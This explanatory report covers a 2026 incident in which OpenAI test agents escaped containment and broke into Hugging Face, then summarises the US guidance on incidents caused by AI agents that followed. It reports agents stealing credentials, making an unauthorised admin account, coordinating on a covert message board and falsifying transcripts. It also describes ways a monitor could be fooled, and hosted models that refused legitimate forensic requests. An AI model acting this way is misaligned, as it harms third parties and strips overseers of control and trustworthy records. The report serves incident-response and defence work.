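The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about 58 hours, as long as Capita took to isolate one employee's device. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. If so, the company found the agents early and spent most of the attack trying to remove them. The agents' last recorded action came on the afternoon of 13 July, after the security team cut network access.

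By the evening of 11 July the agents also had a working login for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents read the responders' messages, but anyone who discussed the shutdown on that platform would have been using an in-band channel. Responders who learn that an intruder is collecting credentials should assume the chat login is among them.

Hugging Face then rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement. In its 16 July announcement, it advised users to replace their access tokens while it was still checking whether the agents had reached any customer data. It later concluded that the agents had opened no customer content except five datasets that seemed connected to the test.

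### Three accounts of the discovery

In its public statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It also credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the agents on its own systems before the two companies' teams spoke.

Hugging Face said it had found the intrusion itself, without knowing which model was behind it. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later wrote that the company had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated, according to FOX Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

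Sources told Reuters that OpenAI didn't notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and called the FBI (*OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say*, 2026). The sources said OpenAI staff found clues in internal logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and that the two companies first discussed the hack on or around 20 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that its reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't respond when asked what they were.

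OpenAI's technical report, published a month later, supports Reuters on the main point. It also mentions the contact on 17 July, which Reuters' sources had left out, but OpenAI asked only about its own data that day.

The report also clarifies that OpenAI's internal alert of 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI writes that this activity played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, they would not have triggered that alert. OpenAI's statement was accurate about the attack on its own network, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that OpenAI had found the Hugging Face break-in.

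The link emerged almost by accident when OpenAI's responders, while investigating the alert, found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. On 20 July they therefore asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts from an OpenAI talk that Hugging Face replied it had already done so because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

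OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face noticed that name. If it was before 20 July, a phone call could have ended the uncertainty sooner, if someone at Hugging Face knew whom to call. A company's printed contact list should therefore include the security teams of its main suppliers and largest customers, because an attack may be coming from one of their networks without their knowledge.

### Why the warnings stopped short

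The agents don't seem to have blocked or altered any of the alerts that OpenAI describes. Staff received them, so a second channel to the same staff would not have helped. The warnings failed because the people who read them either didn't recognize a security incident or didn't tell the people who would have recognized one.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on a server meant to supply them with software packages. Many of these agents were supposed to work alone. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI doesn't name the team or say what it did with this information.

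The scanning alert of 27 June led responders to an ExploitGym run. They worked out that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way to move through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. ExploitGym asks agents to hack software, so the staff may have thought that signs of hacking meant the test was working.

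The clearest warning came on the weekend of 4 July. The agents' activity overloaded the package server, which went down late on Saturday. On Sunday, responders found an administrator account that nobody had authorised. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the server, which also cleared the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had made a new board.

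OpenAI says the leaders handling that incident didn't know about the message board or understand the significance of agents communicating with each other. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote on X that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point", WIRED reports. Yet OpenAI's responders had identified the board eight days earlier. Because the leaders didn't know this, they saw a compromised server and repaired it. Knowing that agents were cooperating to get around their limits would have given them a reason to keep the agents switched off.

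According to WIRED, it is unclear why the staff who knew about the message board didn't tell Stuckey. OpenAI's general explanation is that agents can behave in new ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Understanding this behavior may require alignment researchers, safety staff and security engineers to work together. A researcher could have seen the message board as odd behavior worth studying, and a security engineer could have closed the scanning alert once its source was known.

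This explains May better than it explains July. An unauthorised administrator account is a security incident by any definition. OpenAI also knew from its investigation of the outage that agents had compromised the server, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security expert Jake Williams calls OpenAI's failure to add monitoring at that stage "nothing short of negligence". The criticism is harsh but doesn't depend much on hindsight, because a team that has just removed an agent's administrator account has good reason to watch the agents closely when it restarts them.

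OpenAI has been inconsistent about how much blame it accepts. It writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response, but in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day, it writes "should have".

IANS recommends deciding in advance which agent behaviour counts as an incident, such as scanning or trying to bypass controls, and what responders must then do. Agents in a hacking test scan constantly, so a rule against all scanning would stop every run. A rule against scanning beyond the machines assigned to the test would interrupt far fewer runs, and it would have stopped the one on 27 June without anyone guessing what the agents were doing.

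Even when employees understand an incident, their company may not tell outsiders. Fortune (2026) describes a Reuters report about OpenAI agents that had targeted a German wiki. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about this for weeks but executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any company lawyers had pressured them, but that denial does not cover executives. If the employees are right, better escalation inside OpenAI would not have helped the wiki's owners, who needed someone to tell them about the incident.

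### Whose records to trust

OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. If that rate holds for the whole set, agents falsified parts of about 90 transcripts.

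All the tampering they saw was small in scale, so it probably doesn't change the main story. But an investigator who wants to prove that a particular action happened can't safely rely on one agent's transcript.

OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both findings could be true if the graders and monitors read a different record from the transcripts Wijk and colleagues received, but OpenAI's report doesn't explain the difference. This matters because OpenAI now relies heavily on monitors that read such records.

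*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's description of how it reconstructed the attack. The agents had taken over a third party's machine and used it as a base. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face's team recovered some of the agents' logs from that machine and compared them with logs from its own platform.

Neither set was strictly tamper-resistant, because the agents controlled the outside machine and had administrator access to parts of Hugging Face's systems. But to hide an action completely, they would have had to alter both sets in matching ways, and they may not have known that anyone would compare them. The match between the two companies' lists of stolen credentials is useful for the same reason, since each company compiled its list independently.

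According to noze, a simple search of the logs found just a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had scrambled their traffic. The investigators found the rest only after working out how to decode it.

The METR review left out the earlier incidents during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for a review of 7 to 13 July only. Wijk and colleagues give the agreed starting date as 26 June, but virtually all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. The review therefore provides no independent check on who at OpenAI received which warning, and the public depends on OpenAI's own report and journalists' unnamed sources for that information.

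Wijk and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises, left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and agreed that OpenAI could remove non-public information. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They also write that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

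State attorneys general may learn more. Fifteen of them asked OpenAI to preserve evidence, WIRED reports. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena. This is a legal demand for information, and OpenAI can't narrow it by agreement as it could the scope of METR's review.

### When a supplier's model refuses

The AI models that refused to analyse the attackers' commands for Hugging Face were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze. Both are hosted models, which run on the supplier's computers, and their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

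The attacking agents had no such filters because OpenAI had switched off its own to measure what the models could do. Hugging Face didn't know this at the time, but it saw that its usual tools were refusing requests while the attacker's were not.

Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download, on its own computers. No outside company could then block its requests, and the stolen credentials in the logs stayed inside Hugging Face. Nobody yet knew whose model had carried out the attack, and using OpenAI's hosted models for the analysis would have meant sending the evidence to the company responsible.

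A hosted model's filter can block an investigator's requests even if the model uses none of the victim's servers, logins or networks and keeps running when they fail. The supplier decides what the model may be used for, and the requests look suspicious because they contain an attack. A list of shared dependencies can miss this risk. Paying for a second hosted model may not help, since its filter could block the same material.

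Suppliers can reduce the problem by vetting defenders in advance. After the break-in, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and encouraged other defenders to apply. It is worth applying before an incident, when the team isn't also dealing with an intruder. A vetted team still depends on the supplier's rules and on its service staying up.

Hugging Face had the hardware and staff to run a large model at short notice, which most companies don't have. The furniture maker could instead ask its outside investigators which model they use, where it runs and whether it has ever refused to analyse an attack. An open-weight model can refuse too. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns defenders not to assume that response tools will work on material from a real attacker. Logs from an old attack are enough to test a tool.

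### What OpenAI changed

On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert. By 25 July, the company had halted all training and use of the model that did most of the attacking. In late August, its largest planned training run of the same kind was still on hold.

OpenAI's new rules reverse the default from 27 June, when the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the run. AI monitors must now read the reasoning and actions of OpenAI's most capable models whenever those models use tools in training or tests. When a monitor finds something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

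The two limits together allow up to an hour. That is tolerable for an attack like this one, in which the agents took nearly 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines. Faster agents would require shorter limits, and OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test if nobody answers the page. This makes the safe outcome the default, as does an approval gate that refuses a request when its deadline passes.

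OpenAI is also centralising its response, a plan it announced before US agencies issued their October guidance on such incidents. It will specify which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause a run, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The power to approve a restart needs particular care because the technical report doesn't record who let the tests resume on 7 July, or whether that person had heard about the message board.

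The report doesn't specify which systems the pages to staff depend on. Between the alert on 19 July and the shutdown, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, the same kind of tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool. But a paging system that relies on logins or servers within the agents' reach could fail when staff most need it, so its credentials should be kept where agents can't reach them.

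There is little evidence yet that the new arrangements work. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which means by early on 10 July. But for its investigation, OpenAI had tuned its monitoring to the kinds of behaviour these agents had shown. If the current monitors include that tuning, their success on this incident is weak evidence that they would catch unfamiliar behaviour.

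OpenAI's estimate also covers only the alarm, not how staff would have responded. They might have treated a page on 10 July as they treated the alert on 27 June, although the new rule should make that less likely. The technical report gives no false-alarm rate. If the monitors page staff several times a night over harmless behaviour, they may start clearing alerts as quickly as Claude Code's users approve commands.

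OpenAI plans automated probes to check that its alarms go off. It could test its staff in the same way, by planting a harmless imitation of the July behaviour in a run on a Saturday night and timing how long they take to pause the run. Outsiders would learn more from the published result than from another retrospective estimate.

Outsiders have kept finding incidents before OpenAI does. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees learned of the company's agents' activity on RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages, only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found it. Wiedermann-Moeller's discovery about Hugging Face concerns events in May, so it isn't evidence that the rules OpenAI wrote in the summer failed. But he made it weeks after OpenAI had published its technical report, and researchers told Reuters that the probing seemed to go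 beyond what the report described.

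## US guidance of October 2026 on incidents caused by AI agents

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, issued joint guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which is meant for every organisation that trains or tests highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies say companies that use such agents may also find some of the practices useful.

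By October 2026, the Hugging Face break-in was one of many such incidents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies whose models escaped from test environments over the summer and hacked real organisations or websites.

### What counts as a control incident

The guidance uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, although the term usually means an AI far more capable than any person. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order tells US agencies to use the term in official communications. A Russian news report, *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), gives the order's number as 14434. The definition of an "SI agent" covers any AI system that takes in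 information and acts on its own towards a set goal, so the furniture maker's refund agent would count as one.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set on the task or the measures that keep people in charge. It can happen in training, testing or ordinary use, even if no one outside the company is affected. The Replit agent's deletion of a live database during a declared freeze seems to fit this definition.

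The operator's limits can be explicit or implicit, which is sensible because nobody can list everything an agent shouldn't do. But staff may disagree about whether an unwritten rule existed, or whether breaking it was "significant". The agencies therefore ask each organisation to write its own criteria and severity scores in advance, and they list severity scoring as an area for future work.

A near-miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. Suppose the refund agent finds the finance clerk's approval password in a shared folder and tries it, but the clerk changed it last week. No money moves, so a company that counts only losses would record nothing. Under the agencies' definitions, staff should at least record a near-miss and find out why the agent could open the folder.

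A control incident is one caused by an AI system, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident is one that targets a computer system or its information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server. But an agent can also cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving a machine in a factory. A security team that looks only for intruders may not treat such an incident as its job.

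### Monitors the agent can't reach

The agencies tell operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An agent could therefore also find and exploit a monitor that runs on the same machine. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a law firm's summary of all ten practices, operators should ensure that agents can't access or interfere with monitoring processes and logs.

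Operators should also monitor four layers: the model, the software that gives the model its tools, the machine the agent runs on, and the network. An agent with administrator rights on its machine could edit that machine's log, but a network gateway elsewhere would still have a record of the addresses the agent contacted. An agent's written reasoning may reveal a plan before any network traffic does.

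A monitor on its own server still has to read what the agent writes. If the monitor is an AI model, the agent could write a note claiming the activity is an authorised exercise. The agencies therefore advise treating the agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor, and having people and AI systems attack the monitor in tests.

Operators can also plant "canaries", such as a fake password in a folder that no task requires. Any use of the password suggests that an agent has gone where it shouldn't. False alarms should be rare because nobody has a legitimate reason to use the password, but an agent that never finds it won't trigger an alarm.

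The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering as well as for unintended activity. One way to handle outages and tampering is to have the monitor send a signal every few seconds to a switch that the agent can't reach. The switch stops the agent if the signals stop, so an agent that disabled its monitor would also shut itself down.

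The drawback is that an ordinary software fault could interrupt an expensive training run. Operators might respond by letting the monitor go silent for an hour before the switch acts, which would leave an agent unwatched for that hour. A second monitor on different equipment is a better solution, because the run can continue while staff repair the first. If both fail, pausing the run and saving its state loses much less work than ending it.

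When an agent does something seriously wrong, the agencies recommend stopping it automatically and pausing similar agents. Copies of one model with the same tools and instructions may well be making the same mistake, and checking them one at a time could take too long.

### Checking the facts before a restart

The agencies ask for tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that let investigators reconstruct what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. They also ask operators to keep records of the actions their controls blocked. Fifty blocked attempts to reach the internet caused no damage, but they show what the agent was trying to do.

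Such logs can be too long for people to read. According to Johnson, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models in tests because of the volume of data. The agencies recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from outside the suspect model's family cross-check them. At OpenAI in July, those facts would have included when an agent first left the test network and which credentials it read. A few people can check such facts against the original logs, even if an AI system found them.

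Before restarting agents, operators should rebuild from verified model files, code and settings. They should then test that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

Feeding the agent's recorded actions to the monitors is a more reliable replay than asking the agent to do the task again. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* points out that AI systems may behave differently under similar conditions. The agent might therefore behave well the second time. Staff should also change some details of the recording, since a monitor that recognises only the exact sequence from July will miss a slightly different one in August.

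For incidents during training, the agencies add "training-safe recovery", which means that the repair shouldn't reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident or make later misbehaviour harder to detect. If a company punishes a model each time a monitor catches it, the model may learn to avoid the monitor. The Russian report describes the guidance as a checklist of existing protections with nothing fundamentally new. That is mostly fair, but ordinary software doesn't need this precaution.

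Finally, senior leaders should approve a start or restart only if they are satisfied with the risk, and the company should record the risk it accepted. A rule like this would have created a record of who decided to resume OpenAI's tests on 7 July.

### Phone lines for people

The agencies advise operators to limit messages between agents to intended channels, and to map and restrict any unauthorised routes. The technical controls do not include keeping responders' own conversations out of the agents' reach, and National Law Review's summary of the ten practices lists no separate channel for responders.

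A company could therefore follow the checklist and still plan a shutdown in a chat service that its agents can read. The general rule to give agents only the access they need would help, since an agent that writes software may not need the staff chat. It wouldn't help if an agent's job includes posting there, or if an agent has stolen a login, as the agents in Hugging Face's systems had.

The agencies do ask for drills, so an operator can fill this gap without waiting for new guidance. In a drill, the team could first be told that an agent has been reading the company's chat, and would then have to agree on a shutdown by phone.

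The guidance also recommends that operators "create inbound reporting channels" for people outside the company. Someone whose server is under attack from an AI company's network needs a number to call, and the person who answers must know who can stop the agents. This practice doesn't specify where the channel should run. For complaints about agents, a published phone number that reaches a person on duty would be safer than a mailbox sorted by an AI agent.

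### When an outsider planted the instructions

An action counts as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. In a footnote, the agencies exclude actions caused by prompt injection or a backdoored model, even though the operator never wanted them. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. A backdoored model has hidden behaviour that someone deliberately built in and that a particular signal sets off.

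Once investigators know whether a prompt injection caused the incident, the company can choose a fix that addresses the cause. If it was a prompt injection, the company needs to control what text reaches the agent and how the agent treats it. If the agent broke its limits without being prompted to, filtering its email won't solve the problem.

At first, responders often can't tell whether an agent made a mistake or was manipulated. Suppose the furniture maker's refund agent sends 30 refunds to one bank account. It may have misread a complaint about a delayed delivery, or a customer may have hidden instructions in white text in an email. The payment log looks the same in both cases. To find out, responders have to collect everything the agent read before the first refund. Even then, a suspicious sentence in an email doesn't prove that the agent acted on it.

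Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article that makes this objection. The identity-security company BeyondTrust sponsored the article on the news site BleepingComputer, and one of the company's experts wrote it. The expert argues that investigators usually don't know an agent's intent when an incident begins, but they do have its login, its permissions and a record of its actions.

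The first steps are the same however the incident is classified. The furniture maker should suspend the agent's login, ask the bank to hold the payments, and preserve the logs and emails. It can classify the incident a week later. A team that classified the incident before using its control-incident plan would lose time it needed to stop the payments.

The definition is also unclear when agents working together influence each other. Suppose one agent leaves a note telling others how to reach the internet, and a second agent follows it. The operator didn't instruct the second agent to do this, and it isn't clear whether another of the operator's own agents can be an "adversarial source". The safer reading is to treat the whole group as the source of the incident. Otherwise a company could describe agents that persuaded each other to break the rules as victims of prompt injection.

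### The missing identity layer

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* criticises the guidance from the viewpoint of a company whose systems an agent enters. Its author is the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a cloud security firm that could gain business if companies followed the advice.

The first complaint is that the four monitoring layers leave out identity, meaning the accounts, access tokens and permissions through which an agent acts. A company that rents an agent from a supplier usually can't see the model's reasoning or the machine it runs on, but it can see, for example, that the account "refund-agent" signed in to the payment service at 2:04 a.m. The payment service writes that record, so the agent would have to break into the service to change it.

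This is a good argument for any company in the furniture maker's position. The omission matters less for a laboratory, which can see the other four layers. The guidance does partly cover identity, since the agencies also ask operators to limit agents' access and revoke credentials after an incident. BeyondTrust's expert even considers identity the strongest part of the guidance, though the agencies seldom use the word. The two commentators interpret the guidance in opposite ways, but both conclude that companies should pay more attention to agents' identities, a conclusion that favors the products their firms sell.

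BeyondTrust reports that, in four weeks, the coding agents it studied asked to run about 1.28 million commands in response to about 132,000 requests from people, or nearly ten commands per request. If an agent works under an employee's login, the log attributes all of those commands to the employee. Giving each agent its own login lets investigators tell the agent's actions from the employee's, and lets the company suspend the agent without locking the employee out.

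Revoking access is harder when the keys belong to someone else. BeyondTrust's expert cites OpenCode, which told some users of its hosted service that their keys for AI suppliers such as Anthropic and Google had been exposed. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the supplier that issued a key could cancel it, at the request of an account holder who might not have known about the leak. The agencies tell a laboratory to revoke the credentials it controls, but if its agent has stolen another company's passwords, the laboratory has to reach that company quickly.

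### How long victims waited

TechRadar's second complaint is about the victims. It counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and says about half affected an outside party. None of those parties was training or testing the agent involved, so none belonged to the guidance's main audience.

The agencies tell laboratories to notify organisations whose systems their agents compromised, including those the agents used only to reach another target. They also recommend sharing timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. They don't provide a procedure for victims, who have to use conventional guidance written for intrusions by humans.

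The notifications have often come late. TechRadar gives three examples.

| Company and incident | Delay | What happened at the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: a model sent a made-up tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July | 72 days | Someone detected the tip |
| OpenAI: a breach affecting Australia | 84 days | OpenAI notified Australia |
| Google: Gemini broke into three companies in May | About four months | Google confirmed the breach |

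The figures measure different things, so they can't be meaningfully averaged, and they cover only cases that eventually came out. But each can be compared with the 90 days that many companies keep their logs. With that limit, the Australian investigators would have had six days to copy the earliest records before their systems deleted them. After four months, the victims of the Gemini breach might have had no logs left from May. A company can avoid this by keeping its login records for a year, even if it deletes bulkier logs sooner.

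Victims may not notice an incident themselves. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. Two of the organisations it managed to contact hadn't detected anything, and might never have known if Anthropic hadn't looked back through its records.

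Nobody has a reliable count of the incidents. TechRadar puts the number at more than 80, while Johnson writes that many researchers at the AI companies told reporters that hundreds or even thousands of escapes were possible. The higher estimates are guesses, but they give other laboratories reason to search their old logs, as Anthropic did.

A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, The Vanguard USA reports. If the 72 hours started only when a supplier discovered an incident, the deadline would not have shortened the 72 days in which nobody noticed the false tip to the police. In that case, the law would also need to require checks of old test runs.

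Legal caution may also slow disclosure. The agencies recommend telling the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. A National Law Review article, written by members of a firm that advises companies, suggests running investigations under lawyers' direction where appropriate, so that the company can keep some of the findings out of court. It also predicts that the voluntary practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. Companies would then have a reason to follow the practices, but also to be careful about admitting in writing where they fell short. A company could reduce this conflict by separating the facts a victim needs, such as times, addresses and stolen credentials, from its lawyers' opinion of who was to blame.

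### Outside evaluators and their right to publish

The agencies want companies to work with independent outside auditors, who would assess the companies' controls, monitoring and ability to detect incidents. Auditors can also be an escalation channel, because they don't answer to the company's managers and can report problems to people outside it.

Evaluators can cause incidents as well. SC Media describes a test environment from Irregular, an AI security company, that was supposed to be isolated but could reach the internet. The name of a fictional target matched a real website, and an OpenAI model hacked the real site. Irregular later said that its customers' public disclosures all traced back to the same issue in one test scenario, so laboratories that had thought their tests were separate were affected by the same supplier's mistake. SC Media recommends recording each test's version,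 settings and approver so that customers can later ask whether a fault affected their own runs.

Two laboratories have given outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. It compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

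In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each works within an agreed scope, which may matter more than the redactions, as it did in METR's earlier review of the Hugging Face break-in.

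Johnson reports that critics say OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they don't use established incident response firms. The criticism has some force, because METR now has staff at both companies, so a problem it tends to overlook could go unnoticed at both. But an incident response firm may know a great deal about ransomware and little about agents that cheat on tests. It would make sense to have both kinds of investigator work on a serious incident.

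An evaluator working inside a laboratory also needs a way to contact colleagues outside it. If the evaluator's only laptop and chat account belong to the laboratory, an agent that has taken over the laboratory's systems could read any warning the evaluator sends. A phone and an account from the evaluator's own employer would solve most of this problem, provided the laboratory and the employer had agreed on what the evaluator may send over them.

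### The dismissals at OpenAI

A week before the agencies published their guidance, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

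The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

*The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, from the newsletter thezvi, which is highly critical of the laboratories, presents the firings as further evidence of deep cultural problems at OpenAI. It also quotes David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned the same week. Robinson argued that new rules and laws wouldn't be enough without a change in culture.

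An outsider can't tell from these statements whether the three broke a reasonable rule. A company has good reasons to control how its employees share model secrets, even with an evaluator it trusts. But if employees have to guess which messages to an evaluator could get them fired, they will send fewer, and the evaluator will learn less than the contract allows. The effect on other staff would be much the same even if OpenAI was right about these three.

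A laboratory could avoid much of this uncertainty by writing down what employees may tell an evaluator, which channel they should use, and whom to ask when they are unsure. For urgent safety concerns, it could let employees disclose first and settle any disagreement about confidentiality afterwards. Evaluators would also need to be able to report that a laboratory had punished someone for talking to them.

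### NIST's plans for SP 800-61

NIST intends to revise SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response. Its notice *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2 November 2026) announces IR 8621, a report on a workshop that more than 400 people attended in May. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the revised guide may have two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems. A possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, including those of a system that nobody has hacked. NIST may also update its logging guide.

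Workshop participants raised some of the same problems as the critics of the October guidance. According to ExecutiveGov, they discussed managing agents' accounts better and writing contracts that specify when a supplier must report an incident. They also warned that disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent that can act through several online services. Responders may have to withdraw its permissions in every service at once, so they need a current list of those services stored where the agent can't edit it.

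Workshop participants also heard that agents may fail faster than people can react. Automatic shutdown can deal with the first minutes, but people still have to decide whom to warn and when to restart.

The revision may take a while. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) dates the guide's first edition to 2004 and the two most recent to 2012 and 2025. NIST could restore the 2012 edition's advice on phone calls and paper notices in either part of the next edition, and add a warning that an AI agent may be reading the company's email.
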